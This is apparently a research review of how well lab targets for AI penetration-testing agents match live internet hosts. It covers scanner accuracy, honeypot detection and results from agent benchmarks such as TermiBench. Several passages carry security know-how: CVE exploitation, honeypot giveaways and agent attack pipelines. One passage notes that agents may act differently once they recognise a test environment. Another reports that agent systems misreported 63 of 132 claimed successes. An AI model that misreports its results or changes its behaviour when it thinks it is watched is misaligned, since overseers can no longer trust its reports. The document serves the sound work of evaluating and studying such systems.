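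Services on unexpected ports tend to be less secure. Izhikevich and colleagues found that 11% of SSH services on such ports, compared with 26% on port 22, accepted only cryptographic keys, which are safer than passwords. Many of the services on unexpected ports belonged to cameras, routers and similar devices. To scan quickly, researchers still have to choose ports in advance. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) looked for medical-imaging systems on five ports, and *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* used 31 ports for a wider range of healthcare services. Their totals therefore exclude systems on other ports.

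### Why a version banner can mislead

The version in the banner is nearly always a good guide to a lab host's flaws, because the builder chose a vulnerable version on purpose. It can be misleading on a live host for several reasons.

Linux distributors often backport fixes, which means they repair a flaw in the version their customers already have instead of moving them to a new release that might behave differently. If a distributor repairs Heartbleed in OpenSSL 1.0.1f and leaves the version number alone, the host will still report 1.0.1f. A scanner that relies on the version number will flag the host as vulnerable, and an agent that does the same will waste time on an attack that cannot work.

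The version may also be vulnerable only with certain settings. For example, the Apache 2.4.49 web server contains CVE-2021-41773, but an attacker can't exploit it in the default configuration. The lists that connect products with CVEs also contain mistakes, and the owner of a host can set its banner to any text.

### Checking Shodan, ONYPHE and LeakIX

*Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these problems matter by comparing the vulnerability tags of three commercial scanners with the results of its own tests for 37 CVEs. Shodan labels a tag "verified" if it is based on the reply to a test request and "unverified" if it is based on a banner, and warns that many unverified tags may be wrong.

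For their own tests, Huang and colleagues used Nuclei, an open-source scanner. A Nuclei template describes a request and the reply that a vulnerable service should give. The team checked beforehand that the requests were harmless and tried the templates on lab hosts, many of them from Vulhub, which by June 2024 had environments for 204 CVEs. Six of the 25 templates they tried first did not detect the flaw in the matching Vulhub container, and they repaired four. They used another 14 templates in the study without testing them because the software, such as Microsoft Exchange Server, was too hard to run in a container.

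They then took 104,930 endpoints (address and port pairs) that Shodan had recently tagged with at least one of the CVEs. Between 28 July and 17 August 2024, they tested every reachable endpoint five times for all 37 CVEs and dropped those whose results changed between rounds.

Shodan's verified tags were fairly accurate. For 11 of 17 CVEs, Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of them. But for ten of the CVEs, Nuclei found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable endpoints as Shodan did. Overall, Shodan had failed to flag 52% of the endpoints that Nuclei found vulnerable. Every endpoint came from Shodan's results, so the study could not count vulnerable hosts missing from those results.

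Banner-based tags did much worse. For 18 of 21 CVEs, Nuclei contradicted more than 95% of them. These results are better evidence than Huang and colleagues' other argument, which concerns two CVEs for which Shodan uses both methods. No endpoint had both a verified and an unverified tag for these CVEs, and they take this as proof that even Shodan's own tests contradict its banner-based tags. But if Shodan gives each endpoint only one tag per CVE, the two groups could not overlap, however accurate the banners were.

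ONYPHE's results were similar to those for Shodan's verified tags. For eight of ten CVEs, Nuclei confirmed at least 95% of ONYPHE's detections and found up to 104 times as many. LeakIX, which mainly looks for other kinds of security problems, had only 102 detections on 46 endpoints, so the comparison shows little about its accuracy.

Nobody knew which of these live hosts were vulnerable, and Nuclei is sometimes wrong too. It found nothing for one CVE, while Shodan had reported 51 endpoints and ONYPHE three, so its template for that CVE was probably faulty. A firewall or an unusual configuration can also keep a test from reaching a flaw. Templates that work on a Vulhub container with standard settings may be especially likely to fail in this way on live hosts. Some of the 95% may therefore be vulnerable hosts on which the standard test doesn't work. A security agent that relies on a standard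 exploit could fail on them too.

To have a set of hosts known to be vulnerable or not, the team put 43 containers on the internet for a week, 19 of them vulnerable and 24 not. The containers covered ten CVEs. The team ran Nuclei on local copies of the same containers.

| Result | Nuclei | Shodan | ONYPHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable containers it identified | 15 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 4 of 4 |
| Vulnerable containers it wrongly cleared | 4 | 4 | 0 |
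| Safe containers it called vulnerable | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 1 of 5 |
| Containers with no result | 0 | 9 | 0 |

ONYPHE's column is short because ONYPHE tracked only two of the ten CVEs. Nuclei's four misses came from two templates that the researchers already knew were defective. The researchers report that Shodan found 75% of the vulnerable containers, but that figure excludes three for which Shodan had no result. With those included, Shodan found 63%.

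Shodan's false alarms were far rarer here than on live hosts, and the choice of containers probably explains much of the difference. Most of the safe containers ran a version without the flaw, so their banners were accurate. Only four ran the same version as a vulnerable container but were safe because of a patch or a setting. These four accounted for both of Shodan's false alarms and ONYPHE's only one. Such hosts may be much more common on the internet, where owners have had years to patch and reconfigure old software.

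### Honeypots among the industrial systems

Some hosts that look vulnerable are honeypots, decoys that their owners set up to fool attackers. Mladenov and colleagues looked for honeypots among hosts that appeared to run industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as power grids and water pumps. They used Censys data on 17 industrial protocols and kept only hosts that had completed a handshake. In April 2024 they found 139,876 such hosts and suspected that 20,342, or 15%, were honeypots. By January 2025 the total was about 150,000 and the suspected share was 25%.

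They were most confident about hosts whose replies matched known honeypot software. They also suspected industrial systems in commercial data centres, where there is no machinery to control, and hosts with more than 30 open ports. They gave less weight to signs such as more than ten open ports or a university network. Without the 6,751 low-confidence cases, the share of suspected honeypots in April 2024 falls from 15% to just under 10%.

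The method correctly identified two honeypots that the team had set up, and a Dutch network operator confirmed that four suspected hosts belonged to security researchers. These cases are too few to show how often the method is wrong. It will miss a careful imitation on an ordinary business connection, and it may mistake genuine industrial software that a company runs in the cloud for a honeypot.

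The share of suspected honeypots varied widely by protocol. It was about 8% for Modbus, 61% for WDBRPC (a debugging protocol), and 92% for ProConOS, which some industrial controllers use. Only 41 of the 517 ProConOS hosts seemed real, so a count of exposed ProConOS controllers that included honeypots would be more than twelve times too high.

Honeypots can also create a false trend. In the rounded figures for January 2025, the number of apparently real systems fell from about 119,500 to 112,500 while the total rose, although Mladenov and colleagues write that real systems also increased. Censys (2026) reports about 134,000 hosts with industrial services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024, a change small enough that it could easily come from honeypots. Checking with the owners is often hard because about 70% of these hosts are on consumer and mobile networks (Censys, *2026 State of the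 Internet*, 2026).

Poor labels can distort the totals even more than honeypots do. Durumeric and colleagues found that Shodan listed 216,000 hosts running Codesys, an industrial control product, but only 2,600 of them passed a handshake. Shodan had searched port 2455 for replies containing the words "operating" and "system", which also appear on many ordinary web pages.

Some decoys target scanners. Censys' *Unmasking Deception* describes more than 27,000 hosts that appeared in September 2023 with hundreds of software names in one web-server banner. The names came from Nuclei templates, apparently to make the hosts seem to have every flaw Nuclei could look for. Huang and colleagues kept honeypots in their data and treated them as vulnerable. They thought there were very few, because Shodan had marked only one of 69,369 addresses as a honeypot. But when Mladenov and colleagues tried Shodan's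 honeypot checker on their own two honeypots, it returned errors. Decoys could therefore account for some of the vulnerable endpoints that Nuclei found and Shodan did not.

### How many live hosts have a known vulnerability

No single figure describes what live hosts expose, because each count uses a different group of hosts or services as its denominator. In July 2024, Huang and colleagues collected 956,543 endpoints that Shodan had tagged with CVE-2017-15715 and 721,310 with CVE-2021-40438, both Apache flaws. Both counts are small compared with the 794 million IPv4 services that Censys lists.

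| What was counted | Number | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shodan tags for CVE-2017-15715 | 956,543 | 794 million IPv4 services | 0.12% |
| Shodan tags for CVE-2021-40438 | 721,310 | 794 million IPv4 services | 0.09% |
| Positive Nuclei tests, average per CVE | about 4,400 | about 358,000 tests with a clear result | 1.2% |
| FTP hosts with no sign of encryption | 2.45 million | 5.95 million FTP hosts | 41% |

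The first two rows rely on banners. Both CVEs are among the 18 for which Nuclei contradicted more than 95% of the tags, so fewer than about 48,000 of the endpoints tagged with CVE-2017-15715 would have passed Nuclei's test. Vulnerable hosts without a tag would add to that number. A better denominator would be all live Apache servers, since only they can have either flaw.

The third row comes from the averages that Huang and colleagues published for their five rounds of tests. It can't be generalized to the whole internet because they tested only endpoints that Shodan had already tagged. It is low partly because they tested each endpoint for all 37 CVEs, most of which affect software it didn't run. The FTP figures, which VPNCentral takes from Censys, concern a missing protection rather than a CVE. A weak configuration can therefore be far more common than any one software flaw.

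In a Vulhub test, by contrast, every target is vulnerable, so an agent can score well by reading the version and trying the matching exploit, without having to recognise patched hosts. Huang and colleagues checked banner-based tags for 21 CVEs. If the Nuclei results are right, the same approach would fail more than 95% of the time on live hosts for 18 of those CVEs. Testers could measure this weakness by including safe containers whose banners look vulnerable, like the four in the 43-container experiment.

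## Measuring how closely a lab host matches a live one

A researcher could scan a set of lab hosts the way Censys or Shodan scans the internet, then compare the two sets of results. No study that does this for Vulhub-style hosts has turned up, whether for ports, services or fingerprints, though one may exist. Some researchers assume that their labs are realistic. In *Fingerprint-Driven Automation*, for example, Wang and Li (2026) tested a scanning tool on capture-the-flag platforms. They described the platforms as "real scenarios" with "authentic service responses" but did not compare them with live hosts.

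Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they ran the same vulnerability tests on Vulhub containers and on live endpoints. They wanted to judge scanners, so they didn't measure how similar the two groups were, but the ports in their data differ. The 104,930 live endpoints used 1,244 different ports, whereas the 43 containers that the team put on the internet all used their software's default ports. This comparison is rough because the live group was far larger and came entirely from Shodan's vulnerability tags.

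A proper comparison needs a definition of a close match. Three standard measures suit scan data: the overlap between sets of open ports, the distance between two mixes of services, and how accurately a classifier can separate lab hosts from live ones.

### Overlap of open ports

The simplest measure is the Jaccard similarity J of two hosts' open ports, which is the number of ports open on both hosts divided by the number open on at least one. Nakata and Otsuka used J for scanner findings.

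This measure can be tried on a lab host whose scan has been published. For *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 targets, each with a vulnerable service and either one or three benign services, which have no known exploitable flaw. The scanned host has three benign services, and its vulnerable application is Apache Druid, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Ports 21, 22, 8081, 8082, 8083 and 8888 are open.

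Suppose a live host has ports 22, 80, 443 and 8888 open. It shares ports 22 and 8888 with the lab host, and the two hosts have eight distinct open ports in total, so J = 2/8 = 0.25.

Port 8888 counts as a match here even if the live host runs something unrelated to Druid there. J can also overstate a difference. The agent in Luo's experiment found Druid's control page on port 8081, and ports 8082, 8083 and 8888 are the defaults for other parts of Druid, so Druid probably accounts for four of the lab host's six open ports. If the live host also ran Druid, with those four ports open as well as 22, 80 and 443, J would rise to 5/8, or 0.625. It therefore makes more sense to compare a Druid lab host with live Druid hosts than with live hosts in general.

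Even then, J is hard to interpret without a baseline, because live hosts differ from each other too. For example, a live web server with ports 22, 80 and 443 open and another with only 80 and 443 open have a J of 0.67. A researcher should calculate J for many pairs of live hosts and then check whether pairs of one lab host and one live host score lower. Nobody seems to have published such a baseline, so it isn't clear whether 0.25 is a poor score.

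J also counts every port equally, whether or not it matters to the attack. A Struts container with only port 8080 open scores 1/3 against a live host with ports 22, 443 and 8080 open. Adding SSH would double the score to 2/3, even if no agent tried to log in through it.

### What the published scan reveals about the lab

The scan shows several oddities that a list of ports would not. For example, the FTP service on port 21 returns an error because a directory it needs is missing. Luo and colleagues redrew the benign services until all of them started, but that did not ensure that they worked. Live FTP servers are sometimes misconfigured too, but a broken one is a poor distraction for an agent. In the published run, the agent checked the FTP service once more, received the error and moved on to port 8081.

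Only two of the three benign services, FTP and SSH, are recognisable. The third may use a port that the scan didn't cover. Luo and colleagues write that Nmap covers only ports 0 to 1024 by default, which can't be right, since this scan found ports above 8000. By default, Nmap scans the 1,000 most common ports, which leaves out some well-known services, including the database Redis on port 6379.

That explanation doesn't work for a second published scan, of a host running the vulnerable application Langflow. The agent scanned every port and found Langflow, a directory service and something on port 53, the usual port for looking up internet names, so one benign service is again missing. It may have stopped, or it may accept connections only from the host itself, as many databases do by default. The published output could also be incomplete. If the service was unreachable, the agent had two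 distractions rather than three.

The SSH service is OpenSSH 7.9, released in 2018, although Luo and colleagues say they installed the latest stable versions. It is probably the version that came with Debian 10, the Linux distribution named in the banner. Debian may have backported security fixes to it, so the old version number doesn't mean it is vulnerable, but treating it as safe is still an assumption.

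Finally, Nmap failed to identify the service on any of the four ports that probably belong to Druid. Instead, it printed the names of older programs associated with those port numbers, each with a question mark. An automatic comparison that used these labels would count four services that the host doesn't run.

These two scans, from a collection of 300 hosts, can't show how common such faults are. Luo and colleagues deserve some credit for making the faults visible, since most teams don't publish their scans.

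### Distance between two mixes of services

J compares one host with another. To compare a whole lab with the internet, a researcher can use total variation distance. Let pᵢ be service i's share of all services in the lab, and qᵢ its share on live hosts. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no service in common. It is also the fraction of the lab's services that a builder would have to replace to match the live mix.

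Luo and colleagues drew their benign services at random from a list of 14, which includes two web servers and one program each for SSH, FTP and mail. Among these four types, an even draw gives 40% web, 20% SSH, 20% FTP and 20% mail. For live hosts, *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2021) gives counts from a search for honeypots across 2.9 billion addresses. The search found 67.3 million systems with a common web port open, 18.7 million with the SSH port, 10.4 million with FTP and 7.7 million with mail. The live mix is therefore 64.7% web, 17.9% SSH, 10.0% FTP and 7.4% mail.

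D = ½ (24.7% + 2.1% + 10.0% + 12.6%) = 24.7%, or about 0.25

So a builder would have to replace about a quarter of these services, mostly by swapping FTP and mail for web servers. The result depends on the categories. The web figure leaves out port 443, which encrypted websites use. Adding the 56.1 million systems with that port open raises D to 0.37, but double-counts every system with both kinds of web port. The live figures are also counts of open ports, and as Izhikevich and colleagues showed, an open port often doesn't run the expected service.

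When a builder draws three services from 14 with equal odds, each service appears on an average of 3/14, or 21%, of the hosts. Port conflicts change these odds because the two web servers normally both use port 80, and Luo and colleagues redrew any selection with a conflict. Excluding the 12 of 364 possible sets that contain both web servers lowers each web server's chance to 19% and raises each other service's to 22%. If the vulnerable application itself uses port 80, neither web server can appear, and each of the other 12 services has a 25% chance.

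Live shares are harder to calculate because nobody has a reliable count of all live hosts. Each range below therefore uses two imperfect denominators. The lower figure divides by 187 million, the number of addresses where Srinivasa and colleagues found a relevant open port, though they may have counted some addresses more than once. The higher figure divides by the 67.3 million systems with an open web port, since there must be at least roughly that many live hosts.

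| Service in the lab | Chance of appearing on a lab host | Closest live count | Share of live hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 21% | 18.7 million with the SSH port open | 10–28% |
| vsftpd (FTP) | 21% | 10.4 million with the FTP port open | 6–15% |
| Postfix (mail) | 21% | 7.7 million with the mail port open | 4–11% |
| XRDP (remote desktop for Linux) | 21% | 13,355 recognised as XRDP | 0.01–0.02% |

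SSH may be about as common in the lab as on the internet, but XRDP is roughly a thousand times more common in the lab. The XRDP count comes from *Looking for Honey Once Again*, in which Franzen, Steger and colleagues scanned the internet for remote-desktop services in March 2021. They recognised 1.94 million ordinary ones, of which only 0.7% ran XRDP. Another 1.08 million hosts matched none of their fingerprints. Even if all of them ran XRDP, its share of live hosts would be below 2%.

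The FTP and mail rows make the lab look closer to live hosts than it is, because their live counts include every program of that type. *Detect Me If You... Oh Wait* (Morishita, Hoizumi and colleagues, 2019) lists the most frequent FTP banners in Censys data from April 2018. The three versions of vsftpd in the top ten together account for only 3.9% of the 16.2 million hosts with port 21 open. Other hosts may also have run vsftpd, since a third of the 16.2 million had no banner.

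The list of 14 did come from live data, the most common applications in the search engine FOFA, but Luo and colleagues drew from it evenly and so lost the information about how common each one was. A builder could instead weight the draw by how common each application is. C-CyberBattleSim's *Data Scraping* describes a network simulator that collects Shodan statistics on the services and versions commonly used in a region, then looks up known vulnerabilities for those versions. Using such statistics would bring a lab closer to the live mix, but looking up vulnerabilities by version has the same weakness as all banner-based detection.

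Weighting wouldn't guarantee plausible hosts, because D ignores which services occur together. Suppose half the hosts in one lab run SSH with a web server and the other half run FTP with mail. In a second lab, half run SSH with FTP and half run a web server with mail. The distance between the labs is 0, although no host in one lab runs the same pair of services as any host in the other. A researcher could calculate D over whole combinations of services, but the 150 hosts with three benign services are too few to cover each of the 364 possible sets of three even once.

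### Telling lab hosts from live ones

A classifier can take combinations of features into account. The researcher trains it on scan results from many hosts, labelled as lab or live, and then tests it on other hosts. With equal numbers of each type in the test, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, and 100% means the classifier labelled every host correctly.

This measure is closely related to D. Suppose someone has to guess whether a single service came from the lab or a live host, and both are equally likely. The best strategy is to pick the source where that type of service makes up a larger share, which is right with probability ½ (1 + D). For the four types of service above, D is 0.25, so the probability is about 62%. A classifier that also sees the host's other ports, banners and response times could do much better, because the two groups may differ far more in all these features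 combined than in any one of them.

The classifier will use any difference between lab and live hosts, even an irrelevant one. If every lab host has a private network address and every live host has a public one, it will reach 100% accuracy without learning anything about the services. A score near 50% may mean that the hosts are alike, or only that the features are badly chosen or the classifier is too simple. The researcher also has to keep all copies of a container image in either the training set or the test set, or the classifier may learn to recognise particular images.

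Franzen and colleagues used fingerprints to compare honeypots with genuine Windows machines. They set up several honeypots and genuine machines in a lab, sent them all the same requests, and recorded the fields in the replies. They left out fields such as timestamps, which vary for reasons unrelated to whether a machine is genuine. The similarity of two replies is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of fields that differ, so identical replies score 1 and replies with a single difference score 1/2. They then searched the internet for exact matches to the fingerprints.

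Each of the 1.94 million ordinary remote-desktop hosts matched the fingerprint of a genuine program. The researchers checked a sample and found only five errors among the about 1,100 hosts that responded. This is good evidence that real software in a lab can respond to network requests as it does on a live host, at least in the fields they compared. But many genuine Windows machines matched no fingerprint, apparently because their versions and updates differed from the lab's. A lab with one copy of each program will miss much of this variety.

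### What gives honeypots away

Research on how honeypots fail to pass as live hosts is useful evidence about lab hosts. Most of it concerns low-interaction honeypots, which imitate parts of a service, rather than high-interaction honeypots, which run the real software.

To count honeypots that their operators had not disguised, Morishita and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests for 14 open-source honeypot programs. Most of the tests need only one request and its reply. They checked for false alarms by running the tests on popular websites, official download servers, university mail servers and six household devices, and got no matches. Six devices is a very small sample for Telnet, which such devices often run, but the other groups had hundreds or thousands of addresses. The tests then found 19,208 honeypots on the internet at only 13,417 addresses, because one machine can imitate several services.

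Srinivasa and colleagues used a stricter method to detect nine honeypot programs. They checked each candidate's banner, web content, way of opening a connection and replies to commands, and counted it as a honeypot only if all the relevant checks agreed. They report 21,855 honeypots, although their tables add up to 21,656. The two studies covered different programs in different years, so the higher total does not show that honeypots had become more common.

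Default settings were the biggest giveaway. In Srinivasa's tables, 21,305 of the honeypots, or 98%, still had them. That share can't apply to honeypots in general, because the method recognises known replies and would miss many honeypots that their owners had customised. Morishita and colleagues asked 11 network operators about honeypots left on default settings, and four replied. One of the four referred them to the technical head of a threat-monitoring centre, who said that detection by attackers was "not a big issue".

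Imitations also commonly implement protocols incompletely. One may handle ordinary requests well but support only a few of the real program's options, or respond wrongly to a malformed request. *A Review of Honeypots* (2026) covers 64 papers, of which 21 discuss fixed banners, 16 discuss the handling of malformed packets and 13 discuss limited negotiation of options. These counts reflect what researchers studied, which may not be what attackers rely on.

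A host's services can also look realistic individually but not belong together. Franzen and colleagues consider a machine suspicious if its services would need different operating systems. Srinivasa and colleagues looked for another mismatch, industrial controllers in commercial clouds, and Wang and Li treat more than 30 open ports as a probable sign of faked ports. Mladenov and colleagues used both the cloud and port-count signs.

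These findings apply only partly to Vulhub. A Vulhub container runs the real application, so its protocols should be as complete as a live copy's. Both honeypot counts exclude high-interaction honeypots for much the same reason. Default settings are a bigger concern, because every copy of an entry starts with the same configuration and often the same demonstration pages. Implausible combinations rarely arise on a host with one service, but they are likely when a builder adds services at random. For example, Luo's method could put Druid on the same host as a Windows-style file server, a mail server and a remote desktop.

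Attackers may act differently when they notice differences between a lab host and a live one. For 34 days in 2021, Franzen and colleagues ran an unmodified Windows server and three remote-desktop honeypots in Amazon's cloud, and the Windows server received the most connections. On one busy day it got 63% of the connections that came through a relay at their university, while the simplest honeypot got 1%. The researchers think attackers were avoiding the honeypots, but the relay always sent the same attacker to the same machine, so a few very active attackers could have produced this imbalance by chance. The researchers say the experiment needs repeating on a larger scale.

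### Which mismatches matter to an agent

A mismatch is relevant if removing it would change what the agent does or whether its attack works, which depends on the task. None of the three measures separates relevant mismatches from irrelevant ones.

| How the lab host differs | Matters if the agent has to | Matters little if the agent |
|---|---|---|
| It runs no other services | Choose which service to attack | Already knows the vulnerable service |
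| The service is on its default port | Find it with a quick scan | Scans every port |
| Common programs are missing | Run commands after breaking in | Only reads a secret through the flaw |
| It has no customer data or staff accounts | Find valuable files or passwords | Stops once it has a shell |
| It has the kernel of another machine | Use a kernel flaw to become administrator | Attacks only a web application |

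The third row comes up in Luo's experiments. The team installed only what each service needed, which they considered realistic. Some attempts to open a shell failed because the attack relied on a program that the container lacked but many live servers would have had. In this respect the lab was probably harder to attack than many live servers, so a mismatch doesn't always make an agent look better than it is.

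Whether an attack works can depend more on a single setting than on all the visible differences between two hosts. Huang and colleagues tested for CVE-2022-36804, a flaw in Bitbucket, a program for storing and sharing source code. To exploit it, an attacker needs to be able to read at least one repository, and the manufacturer advised customers who couldn't update immediately to turn off public repositories. If a lab host had a public repository and a live host didn't, the two could have the same ports, services and Bitbucket version, and score almost perfectly on every measure, yet an outsider's attack would work only in the lab. Conversely, the Druid host scored 0.25 against the invented live host, but the same attack could work just as well on a live Druid server with different open ports and the same vulnerable configuration.

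Some mismatches that are harmless in a test become a problem in training. In Luo's collection, vsftpd is always a benign service. An agent trained on these hosts could learn to ignore vsftpd, which would improve its lab score but make it overlook a badly configured vsftpd server on a live network. The collection handles Redis better. It is benign on some hosts and vulnerable on others, so the agent has to examine it.

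An agent might also recognise the lab from details such as a private address or an empty file system. These details do not affect whether an exploit works, but an agent that takes them as signs of an exercise may act less cautiously than it would on a company network, or keep looking for a flaw because it assumes there must be one. This mismatch would matter in a test of how an agent behaves, as opposed to whether it can break in.

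The only way to be certain whether a difference matters is to change it, keep everything else the same and rerun the trials. For example, Luo and colleagues could repair the FTP server on the Druid host and see whether agents then use more of their limited steps on that server.

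## Experiments that add harmless services to the target

In most tests on Vulhub containers, the vulnerable service is alone on its host, so the agent never has to choose what to attack. Two experiments added varying numbers of benign services and counted how often agents still broke in. Wuyuao Mai and colleagues at Fudan University published the first in September 2025, in *Shell or Nothing*, along with TermiBench, their collection of lab hosts. Luo and colleagues published the second in June 2026. It extends the first but isn't an independent check on it, because most of the second team also work at Fudan and five people worked on both.

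### What the two experiments have in common

Both teams searched the CVEs from 2015 to 2025 for flaws that allow remote code execution, affect free, open-source software and work reliably in a lab. Each team kept 30, and 27 are in both collections. TermiBench's 30 CVEs affect 25 services, including the search engine Elasticsearch, the web publishing system Drupal and the map server GeoServer. Luo and colleagues also report 25 services, but their table lists 23.

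Both teams chose their benign services at random from the FOFA-based list of 14 common programs that Mai and colleagues compiled. The list has web, SSH, FTP, mail and remote-desktop programs; four databases (MySQL, PostgreSQL, MongoDB and Redis); and one program each for name lookups, user directories, messages between devices and Windows-style file sharing.

The agent starts with the target's address or a range of addresses. It gets no service names, versions or hints, and it has to open a shell on the target.

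| | TermiBench | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benign services per host | 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 | 1 or 3 |
| Hosts built | 510 | 300 |
| Hosts attacked | 230 | 300 |
| Attempts per host | 5 | 3 |
| Agents | TermiAgent, VulnBot and PentestGPT | One simple agent |
| Language models | 7 | 19 |

In both experiments, a host counts as compromised if at least one attempt succeeds.

Mai and colleagues call their targets "real-world" hosts, but these are lab hosts that the team built with real vulnerabilities and kept on isolated servers. Their reason for stopping at seven benign services is also odd. They inferred from FOFA data that most home computing environments run no more than seven services at once, yet few people run GeoServer or Elasticsearch at home. Durumeric and colleagues also found that FOFA keeps many outdated entries, which may have affected the programs Mai's team chose.

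### Why VulnBot did worse on TermiBench

Mai and colleagues wanted to show that capture-the-flag tests make agents look better than they are. They tested VulnBot, a system of several cooperating language-model agents, on the 33 flag tasks of AutoPenBench and on 230 TermiBench hosts. With DeepSeek-V3, VulnBot solved nine of the flag tasks (27%) but opened a shell on only 15 of the hosts (6.5%). The team attributed much of VulnBot's poor result to its inability to handle hosts with many benign services.

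Their own figures don't support this. VulnBot solved two of the 30 hosts with no benign services (6.7%) and 13 of the 200 hosts with them (6.5%), so its success rate had dropped even without benign services.

Much of the drop probably comes from comparing different kinds of tasks. Eight of VulnBot's nine successes were on AutoPenBench's 22 artificial exercises, and it solved only one of the 11 tasks that use a CVE. Its success rate on those CVE tasks was 9%, compared with 7% on the TermiBench hosts with a single service. These rates are based on one and two successes, which are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that VulnBot was good at exploiting CVEs even on AutoPenBench.

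Benign services may still have made some difference to VulnBot. Across the four models the team tried with it, VulnBot broke into 5% of the hosts with one or two services, 2.5% of those with four and 1.5% of those with six or eight. The team points out that 21 of VulnBot's 27 successes were on hosts with at most four services, but about 15 would be expected there even if the number of services made no difference, because 130 of the 230 hosts had at most four.

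### The effect of hints

Hints had a larger and clearer effect. AutoPenBench's instructions often specify where the agent should start and how it should attack. In one task, they include a username and password, the location of the flag and the tool to use. Mai and colleagues rewrote all 33 instructions to include only the address range and the goal of getting the flag, then reran the tests.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved with hints | Tasks solved without hints |
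|---|---|---|
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 of 33 | 10 of 33 |

This is a much better comparison than AutoPenBench against TermiBench, because the machines, the agents and the goal stayed the same. Without hints, VulnBot lost about two thirds of its successes, and its success rate with DeepSeek-V3 (9%) was close to its rate on TermiBench. Some tasks may have become unfairly hard, since an agent can't discover every password by scanning. Even so, anyone comparing two benchmarks should first check what information each gives the agent.

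Even with hints, agents often fail. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents which CVE to exploit in each of 20 tasks. They tested three systems, each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and ran every task three times. They read through all 360 runs and found 69 valid successes. The best combination of system and model solved half of the tasks in at least one of three runs. Failures were concentrated in two stages, confirming which service or page contained the flaw and getting the exploit to work. Getting the exploit to work would be just as hard on a host with only one service.

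The systems had reported 132 successes. In 63 of these cases, they had misjudged the outcome, lacked proper evidence for it, or produced the expected result by guessing or some other invalid method. Relying on the systems' own reports would have nearly doubled the measured success rate.

### Shells and broken commands

TermiBench also has a harder goal than AutoPenBench because it requires a shell instead of a flag. To get a shell, an agent usually has to make the target connect back to a program listening on the agent's machine. An experimenter could measure how much this matters by placing a flag on the TermiBench hosts and asking some agents for the flag and others for a shell. Mai and colleagues did not run this experiment, so the effect of the goal is unknown.

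A shell doesn't necessarily give full control of a host either, although Luo and colleagues treat it as full compromise. With DeepSeek-V3, TermiAgent opened shells on 128 TermiBench hosts, but only 46 of the shells had administrator rights.

PentestGPT compromised none of the 230 hosts with any of four models. Its developers designed it to advise a human tester, who runs the commands and reports back, but Mai and colleagues used an automated version in which software does the human's part. In more than half of the attempts, PentestGPT produced a scan command that still had a placeholder instead of the target's address, so the command would have failed however many services the host had.

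The zero also comes from an old version of PentestGPT. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared an older PentestGPT system, which needs a human operator, with a newer one that works alone. The newer system, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three of the paper's public targets, while the older one, running Kimi K2.5, never finished two of them. Three targets are very few, and both the model and the software changed, but the result shows that the zero does not describe current versions of PentestGPT.

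VulnBot had a similar technical problem with GPT-5, which solved three TermiBench hosts while the weaker DeepSeek-V3 solved 15. GPT-5 scored lower because it wrote longer commands that chained several programs together, and the VulnBot software that connected it to the target couldn't run them.

### TermiAgent on hosts with one to eight services

Mai and colleagues built their own agent, TermiAgent. It stores what it has learned as a tree, with a branch for each service and each possible attack, and shows the language model only the branch it is working on. It also has 1,378 exploits that a language model gathered from public code repositories and packaged to run without further setup, plus 1,077 from Metasploit.

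| Agent and model | 1 service | 2 services | 4 services | 6 services | 8 services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-8B | 47% | 52% | 34% | 60% | 48% |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

The first column covers 30 hosts and each of the others 50. One service means the vulnerable service alone.

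Benign services do not seem to have been a serious obstacle for TermiAgent. Across all four models, it broke into 43% of the hosts with one service and 54% of those with eight. With Qwen3-30B, its success rate rose from 40% to 72% as services were added. The rate fell only with DeepSeek-V3, and only after an initial rise.

Seven extra services probably didn't make a host easier to attack. The team built 120 hosts at each level with benign services and picked 50 at random, so one level may have more of the easily exploited CVEs than another, which could partly explain the result. This can't explain why the results for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B moved in opposite directions on the same hosts, so chance probably also played a part. A better test would use the same CVEs in the same proportions at every level.

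The Qwen3-8B row also contains an error. The five counts behind its percentages are 14, 26, 17, 30 and 24, which add up to 111, but the table in *Shell or Nothing* gives the total as 131, and a second table repeats that total. If the 17 is a misprint for 37, the total is correct and the success rate with four services is 74% instead of 34%. With GPT-5, TermiAgent compromised 91 of 230 hosts, or 40%, although the paper states that it compromised over half with every selected model.

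Mai and colleagues tested which parts of TermiAgent mattered by removing them and running it again with Qwen3-30B. Without the exploits packaged from public repositories, the number of compromised hosts fell from 118 to 83. When the model received the whole tree instead of only the relevant branch, TermiAgent failed on 79 of the 118 hosts it had compromised before. This selective memory clearly helped, but the results don't show that it helped more on hosts with more services. Mai and colleagues think it is especially important on those hosts, because the largest group of lost hosts, nearly 20, had eight services. But TermiAgent had also started with the most successes in that group. It lost a little over half of its 36 successes there, compared with nearly three quarters of its 82 successes on the other hosts.

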